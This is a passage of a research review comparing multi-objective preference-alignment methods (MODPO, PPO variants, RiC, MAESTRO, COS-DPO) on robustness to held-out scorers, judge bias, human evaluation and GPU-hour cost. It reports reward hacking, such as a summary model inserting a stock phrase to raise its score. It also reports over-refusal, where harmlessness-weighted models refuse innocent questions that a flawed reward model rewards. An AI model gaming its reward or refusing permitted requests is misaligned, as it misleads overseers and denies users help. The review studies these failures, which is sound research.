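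*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training can make a reasoning model exploit its reward more during later online training. "Conservative" here means DPO with a large β, which keeps the model close to the reference model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons is at most

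$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The limit holds however the policy learns from the comparisons, so it covers DPO-type methods as well as PPO.

Even with p = 1, the logarithm for 10,000 comparisons is about 9.9, so drifting beyond a divergence of 9.9 can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data would raise the limit by only 11%. Zhou and colleagues had about 10,000 safety pairs and compared models at a divergence of about 15, where both methods may have drifted further than their data could justify. The figure of 9.9 is only a rough guide, because the theory treats each response's reward as independent, whereas real models generalize from one response to another.

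In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized by choosing among sampled responses or reweighting them, so the experiments don't test PPO or DPO directly.

### Re-scoring the same responses

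Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a ranking holds under a different scorer. They took the responses that each method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, and graded them with reward models not used in training, one for each objective. Because the responses stayed the same, any change in the fronts came from the scorer.

Lee and colleagues' PPO-trained model, MAESTRO, still had the outermost front on both datasets under the different scorer. RiC's front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues explain that RiC is especially dependent on particular reward models because it learns to reproduce their behavior. They show the new fronts only as plots, so the size of the changes is hard to judge.

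This result casts doubt on RiC's high rankings elsewhere. RiC had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on HH-RLHF in two earlier studies, but under the unseen scorers it did worse than the reinforcement learning methods on that dataset. ParetoHqD may have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues chose its training examples with the same reward models they later used to evaluate it, and they didn't re-score its responses with different ones.

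MAESTRO optimized its reward models directly and still kept its lead in this test, which also weakens the idea that PPO depends most on its scorer. One possible reason is that it trained conservatively, for a single epoch with a KL coefficient of 0.2 and a target divergence of 3. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a policy that stops early can still be in the region where proxy and true reward rise together. A longer PPO run might not have transferred as well to a different scorer.

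The re-scoring, like the rest of the study, left out purely offline methods such as MODPO, so it doesn't show how a different scorer would have changed an offline front.

### Small reward models and easy refusals

Many of the studies share reward models, so their results are less independent than they look. Gu et al. and Lee et al. both used public harmlessness and helpfulness models built on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. That size is near the bottom of the range that Aouad et al. tested as imperfect proxies. If one of these models consistently scores some kinds of response wrongly, the same error can appear in several papers.

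Other objectives have even narrower scorers. Lee and colleagues measured humor with a classifier that labels text as humorous or not, which they note favors brief, casual replies over long explanations. A model can therefore raise its humor score by writing less, and some of the measured conflict between humor and helpfulness may be a conflict between short and long answers.

The re-scoring test exposed a more serious fault in the harmlessness reward model. On HH-RLHF, models that weighted harmlessness heavily refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, while the held-out model penalized them. As a result, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives. BeaverTails didn't have this problem because its prompts are dangerous and a refusal is usually the right answer.

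Refusals may also exaggerate the trade-off. The harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked two responses the same way only 26.0% of the time on HH-RLHF, and 26.1% on BeaverTails. We'd expect less conflict on HH-RLHF, where many of the questions are ordinary and a good answer can be both helpful and safe. The similar figures suggest that the harmlessness model gives detailed answers lower scores in general. With a better scorer, some of the trade-offs these methods are trained to make might disappear.

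How a scorer that overvalues refusals affects the comparison between PPO and MODPO depends on the prompts. Zhou and colleagues used dangerous prompts, so PPO's small lead on harmlessness may well be real even if it came from refusing. On ordinary prompts, such a scorer would reward PPO for making its model less useful. MODPO could also train a model to refuse too often, but only if its labels or margins favored refusals among the stored responses.

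### Gemini's verdict on online DPO

Gupta and colleagues recognized that their methods might have exploited the reward models, so they also used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO, their on-policy DPO method, with those from each baseline. The criteria were helpfulness and harmlessness for the assistant task, and quality and conciseness for Reddit summaries.

The models answered each prompt at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Gemini compared the answers on one quality at a time, with each pair presented in both orders. A verdict counted only if it was the same both times, since language models can favor whichever answer comes first. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one quality and at least tie on the other.

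MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the baselines'. Its advantage was smallest against the reinforcement learning model that also received its objective weights in the prompt, and the advantage was clearer on the assistant task than on summaries.

The low end of this range could be due to chance. If the Gemini comparison produced a winner on 750 of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates would be about 2.7 percentage points. A 3-point gap would be about one standard error, and a 15-point gap more than five. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

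Checking both orders doesn't remove other biases. MO-ODPO's responses were longer on average, and language-model judges often prefer longer answers. Gemini may also favor text from a related Google model, but this matters less because every method used PaLM 2. A refusal would have been hard to beat on the harmlessness question alone, since the judge checked for offensive content, help with illegal acts and careless advice. The requirement to at least tie on the second quality made blanket refusals a poor strategy.

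In the examples, when factual accuracy had a high weight, the prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning model added a sentence beginning "The post is about" to most of its summaries. A reward score could easily hide this failure, which Gupta and colleagues identify as reward hacking. Other common signs of reward hacking, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, are long, confident answers that are no more helpful and repeated rare words that happen to score well.

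None of this settles how offline training compares with PPO, because Gemini scored neither MODPO nor a PPO model. The direct test is still Zhou and colleagues' experiment with GPT judges, where MODPO's lead was marginal.

### Human evaluations

Human judgments of multi-objective DPO are scarce. The most substantial come from *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 335 people who had recently experienced a mental health disorder and turned 150 of the responses into patient profiles. GPT-5 played these patients and ranked answers from Mistral-7B to produce preference labels for training.

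In the first experiment, GPT-5 judged each model's answers to 600 new questions. The percentages are average win rates against all the other models.

| Method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO, equal weights | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint-loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| DPO soups | 52.5% | 58.4% |

MODPO reduced empathy somewhat but clearly improved safety. At about the same level of safety, it was more empathetic than joint-loss DPO, which combines the preference pairs for both objectives in a single loss. The study trained MODPO at only one weight vector here, so it didn't produce a front.

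Six licensed clinicians compared the original Mistral model with a version trained with MODPO on six objectives. They answered seven questions about each of 100 pairs of responses, without knowing which model had written which response. On every question, they preferred the MODPO model's responses more often, although the margin was smaller for safety and overall preference. Two larger groups of online participants gave consistent results. One group compared MODPO with the original model, and the other compared two versions of MODPO.

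The clinicians often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.184 for safety and only 0.048 for overall preference. Six experts can identify a large improvement despite this much disagreement, but they would struggle to tell apart two similar methods.

The study also gives a rare measurement of how far a language-model judge can exaggerate a preference. The published counts imply that clinicians favored MODPO on 64 questions and the original model on 27, with 9 ties. GPT-5 chose MODPO on every question where the clinicians had an overall preference, so it picked the same overall winner but greatly overstated the margin. Beikzadeh and colleagues report that GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of these questions, and they present this as comparable to agreement between clinicians. But that figure is just MODPO's share of the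 clinicians' decisions.

One likely reason is that GPT-5 had also supplied the training labels. It used different patient profiles for the test, but any biases it had in every role would have affected both the training labels and the test scores. In this respect the experiment resembles one with an oracle reward model, and it favors methods that learned the oracle's preferences well.

No published human evaluation appears to have compared an offline multi-objective method with multi-objective PPO. The study with clinicians and online participants had no reinforcement learning baseline, so they never judged a PPO model. Cheng and colleagues' twelve volunteers compared UC-MOA only with RiC. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation of their study.

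## What the fronts cost in GPU-hours

The other main argument for offline training is that it uses less compute. MODPO takes roughly a quarter to a third as many GPU-hours per model as PPO, and the ratio is fairly consistent across studies. But a developer who wants a whole front has to train every model on it, so one PPO model that is given the objective weights in its prompt can take fewer GPU-hours than a set of MODPO models.

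### MODPO and PPO, model by model

| Task | MODPO, hours per model | PPO, hours per model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Zhou and colleagues | 4.0 | 13.8 | 3.45 |
| Question answering, Zhou and colleagues | 9.4 | 34.0 | 3.62 |
| Assistant, Gu and colleagues | 102.8 | 454.6 | 4.42 |

The last row divides totals of 514.19 and 2,272.84 hours by the five weight vectors each method covered. The hours per model differ enormously between the two studies, but the ratio between the methods' hours doesn't, so the ratio better indicates how much compute another developer would save.

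Longer text didn't change the ratio much either. Zhou and colleagues allowed 256 tokens for a prompt and response in the safety task and 1,424 in question answering. Both methods took about 2.4 times as many GPU-hours on question answering, which also used a different dataset.

The reported figures are for training one language model and exclude reward models. In the safety task, MODPO's margin model was also one end of its front, so six models took six runs. Those runs took about 24 GPU-hours in total if the DPO run that trained the margin model took as long as a MODPO run. Six PPO models took about 83 GPU-hours, plus the time to train two small linear reward models.

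### Totals for a whole front

Three other studies report the cost of a whole front for two objectives. The number of PPO or MODPO models is in parentheses.

| Method | Gu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Cheng and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Lee and colleagues, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective PPO | 2,272.84 (5) | 726.5 (10) | 101.94 (11) |
| MODPO | 514.19 (5) | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 923.68 | 69.5 | 18.53 |
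| RiC | 132.47 | 20.3 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | – | – | 20.37 |
| The study's own method | ParetoHqD, 55.87 | UC-MOA, 11.3 | MAESTRO, 8.95 |

Each group found its own method the cheapest. All three groups downloaded public reward models, so none of the totals includes reward-model training.

The first column understates the compute PPO and MODPO need relative to the other methods, which covered eleven weight vectors. At the same number of GPU-hours per model, eleven PPO models would take about 5,000 GPU-hours and eleven MODPO models about 1,131. MODPO would then need more compute than Rewarded Soups, which needs only two PPO runs for two objectives. The two methods need about the same compute at nine weight vectors.

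RiC used almost the same amount of compute in the second and third columns, even though HH-RLHF has about five times as many training prompts as BeaverTails. This is probably because RiC's main stage runs for a fixed number of steps, which Lee and colleagues set at 20,000. PPO, by contrast, needs more compute as the number of prompts grows. If MAESTRO made one pass over HH-RLHF with the same compute per prompt, it would take about 48 hours, more than twice RiC's total. MAESTRO's advantage over RiC may therefore depend on the smaller dataset.

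The totals may not count the same stages, either. In Lee and colleagues' figures, eleven PPO runs take exactly 5.5 times as many GPU-hours as the two runs in Rewarded Soups, so these totals can't include a shared stage, such as the supervised fine-tuning before PPO. RiC's total presumably includes supervised fine-tuning, since that is most of the method. If the omitted stage took more than about 11 hours, MAESTRO would use more GPU-hours than RiC even on BeaverTails.

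Gu and colleagues' totals are consistent with a shared stage of about 24 GPU-hours plus 450 GPU-hours for each PPO run. Leaving out the shared stage doesn't affect the comparison between PPO and MODPO if both start from the same fine-tuned model.

### Why one PPO run took 455 hours and another took 9

Training a PPO model took about 455 GPU-hours in Gu and colleagues' experiments and 9.3 in Lee and colleagues', a factor of about 49. Both groups trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on Llama-2 7B, so neither model size nor the number of trained parameters explains the difference.

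The table converts each run's GPU time into GPU-seconds per sampled response, assuming one response per prompt, three passes over the data for Zhou et al., and one pass for the others. Only Zhou et al. and Lee et al. list the number of passes.

| Study | GPU | Responses sampled | Hours per PPO model | GPU-seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A100 | 30,000 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
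| Cheng and colleagues | A100 | 160,000 | 72.7 | 1.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, safety | A100 | 24,000 | 13.8 | 2.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | V100 | 160,000 | 454.6 | 10.2 |

Dataset size accounts for a factor of about 5.3. The remaining factor of about 9 is the difference in GPU-hours per response, which seems to come mostly from hardware and software. Cheng and colleagues used the same dataset and base model as Gu and colleagues, but trained their PPO models in less than a sixth of the time.

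The V100 is an older chip with about 40% of the A100's peak half-precision speed, so the chip alone probably explains a factor of 2 or 3. Gu and colleagues also loaded their models in 8-bit, which saves memory but can slow generation.

ParetoHqD's GPU-hours give a separate estimate of how slow generation was on this setup. Three models answered 10,000 prompts each, which took 46.7 GPU-hours (about 83.5% of the total), or 5.6 GPU-seconds per response. At this speed, generating 160,000 responses would take about 249 GPU-hours, more than half the total for a PPO run, before any scoring or training.

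Response length probably matters little, because all three groups that used Llama-2 capped assistant answers at 128 tokens in evaluation. The number of training steps is harder to rule out, because Gu and colleagues don't list their PPO batch size or number of passes over the data. A second pass would halve their GPU-hours per response. The software also differed. Lee and colleagues used the public library TRL, and Cheng and colleagues used the code released with RiC.

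Cheng and colleagues' own figures are also hard to reconcile. Their two PPO runs for Rewarded Soups took 69.5 hours, or about 35 each, which is half as long as one of their multi-objective PPO models took. In the other two studies, the two kinds of run used about the same number of hours. An extra reward model shouldn't double the hours, since Cheng and colleagues' reward models are much smaller than the policy.

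### A formula for the total cost

The cost of a front, including its use, is roughly

$$C = R + D + N P + Q I$$

- R is the cost of training the reward models.
- D is the cost of generating and labeling data before policy training.
- N is the number of policies, and P is the cost of training each one.
- Q is the number of answers that users request, and I is the extra cost of each answer compared with running a single model.

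Searching over training settings multiplies NP by the number of settings tried. Human labeling also costs money, but it doesn't appear in GPU-hours.

Multi-objective PPO trains one model per weight vector, and the GPU-hours for each run include generating responses. MODPO also trains one model per weight vector, but each run takes fewer GPU-hours, and it needs one fewer reward model. Rewarded Soups and multi-objective decoding train only one model per objective, but decoding uses more GPU-hours at inference because it runs all its models for every answer.

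Most of ParetoHqD's compute goes to D, which doesn't grow with the number of weight vectors. Gu and colleagues report that each extra fine-tuning run takes 0.558 hours, but that figure covers only the 100 examples in the first stage. The second stage adds 50 more, which brings the total to about 0.84 hours per weight vector. This matches the 16.47% of the total that they attribute to fine-tuning.

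However, their total seems to leave out part of D. Selecting the best examples took 0.03% of the total, about one GPU-minute, which is too little time to score 160,000 responses with two reward models. Scoring is much faster than generation, so the omission is probably small.

### When one conditioned PPO model is cheaper

MAESTRO learns to follow many weight vectors in a single run. In this experiment, that run took 8.95 hours, compared with 9.27 for an ordinary PPO run, even though MAESTRO samples eight extra responses for every 64 to update its distribution of weights.

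Suppose a conditioned PPO run takes k times as many GPU-hours as an ordinary one. The conditioned model then takes fewer GPU-hours than a set of MODPO models once the number of weight vectors exceeds k times the ratio of an ordinary PPO run's GPU-hours to a MODPO run's. The table gives the smallest such number, ignoring reward models.

| k | Safety, ratio 3.45 | Question answering, ratio 3.62 | Assistant, ratio 4.42 |
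|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 14 |

These figures are illustrative because they combine k from one study with GPU-hour ratios from others, and no study has timed MODPO and a conditioned PPO model on the same hardware and data. They still suggest that MODPO takes fewer GPU-hours only for small sets of models. With k = 1, a conditioned PPO model would take 13.8 GPU-hours on the safety task, compared with 24 for six MODPO models. A developer who needs only one trade-off would save about 10 GPU-hours with MODPO.

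Reward-model training shifts the break-even point slightly in MODPO's favor. If PPO's extra reward model took as many GPU-hours to train as one MODPO policy, the first row would become 5, 5 and 6. Tuning could shift the break-even point further. A developer who tries nine settings for PPO and one for MODPO would use about 124 GPU-hours on the safety task, enough to train 31 MODPO models.

### Conditioning an offline model

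Offline methods can also train a single model for all weights. In 2025, Ren, Xiao and colleagues applied this idea to DPO in *COS-DPO*. Several of them worked at Amazon, where product search must balance relevance against other goals whose importance varies by product category. Changing the weights for one category typically meant retraining and retuning the ranking model.

At each training step, COS-DPO draws a weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution, gives it to the model as input, and minimizes the weighted sum of the DPO losses for the objectives. For language models, the weights modify learned vectors placed before the prompt, so the model's architecture stays the same. After one training run on stored data, the user can choose any weight vector.

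This reduces both N and P. To illustrate with the safety figures again, one conditioned offline run would take about 4 GPU-hours if it needed no more training than a MODPO run. It might take 8 if each objective had its own set of comparisons and every pass had to cover both. A conditioned PPO run would take 13.8. The offline run would take fewer GPU-hours than the PPO run as long as it needed less than about 3.45 times the training of a single MODPO model.

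However, COS-DPO is a conditioned form of DPO loss weighting, and loss weighting only approximates the optimum that MODPO and PPO are designed to reach. A conditioned version of MODPO would keep that optimum as its target and use a similar number of GPU-hours. But it would have to handle weight vectors that give the main objective little or no weight, and these make the MODPO loss unstable.

Ren and colleagues also show how to change the strength of the KL penalty without retraining. Let s₀ be the reference model's score for a response, and s the score from a model trained at β. The best scores at a penalty of cβ are

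$$s_{c\beta} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)s_0 + \frac{1}{c}\,s$$

Doubling β, for example, gives a model halfway between the trained model and the reference model. Trying three values of β for six weight vectors would take 18 MODPO runs, or 72 hours on the safety task, but only one COS-DPO run. However, combining the scores requires running both models for every answer. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective changes with β in the same way, so in principle the method also works for PPO and MODPO models.

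The baselines in *COS-DPO* include MODPO, DPO soups and DPO loss weighting, but not PPO, so the paper doesn't test whether the lower-compute model would match the front of a conditioned PPO model.

### Savings from cheaper runs and from fewer runs

Studies often report one overall saving in GPU-hours that combines two sources. Training without reinforcement learning reduces the GPU-hours per run, and training one model for all preference weights reduces the number of runs. Multiplying these two reduction factors gives the overall saving.

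| Comparison with one PPO model per weight vector | Fewer runs | Cheaper runs | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO, Zhou and colleagues, safety | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| MODPO, Gu and colleagues | 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Rewarded Soups, Lee and colleagues | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues | 11 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| UC-MOA, offline stage only, Cheng and colleagues | 10 | 8.2 | 82 |

UC-MOA's offline stage took 8.9 hours, compared with 726.5 for ten PPO models. Most of the saving comes from training one model instead of ten. The remaining factor of 8.2, from using fewer hours per model, may be too high because of the unexplained gap between Cheng and colleagues' two kinds of PPO run. Using the 35-hour figure from Rewarded Soups would reduce it to 3.9, close to MODPO's factor.

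Generating new responses and training on them added little to UC-MOA's compute. Each round took 1.2 GPU-hours, so two rounds raised the total to 11.3. On Reddit summaries, the total rose from 2.0 GPU-hours to 2.8, compared with 216.9 for PPO. A method can therefore use some newly generated data without the compute that PPO's constant sampling requires. Cheng and colleagues warn that training the utility functions can take a lot of compute, and they don't list that compute separately. With only two objectives, though, the functions are tiny networks compared with a 7-billion-parameter model.

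ParetoHqD saves compute in a third way, by using less data. Each of its eleven models trains on only 150 examples, so it takes about 5.1 GPU-hours, 89 times less than a PPO model. Avoiding reinforcement learning alone doesn't save that much.

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports saving up to 93.63% of GPU training hours compared with earlier alignment methods, a factor of about 16. The method leaves the main model unchanged and trains a second model, with 1.1, 7 or 13 billion parameters, to rewrite the main model's answers. The prompt lists the qualities to improve, and training uses supervised fine-tuning on pairs of weaker and stronger responses. One rewriter can serve many main models, and the researchers tested ten, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose parameters they couldn't access.

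Training MetaAligner's rewriter requires only labels showing which response is better on each objective, so it doesn't require a reward model if those labels already exist. For HH-RLHF, the labels came from public reward models. For two other datasets, they came from GPT-4 and mental health experts, and GPU training hours don't measure the cost of either.

The rewriter also adds compute to every answer. If each rewrite took one GPU-second, 360,000 answers would cancel out a saving of 100 GPU-hours in training, and a busy service could reach that number quickly. Once trained, MODPO and MAESTRO add almost no compute per answer.
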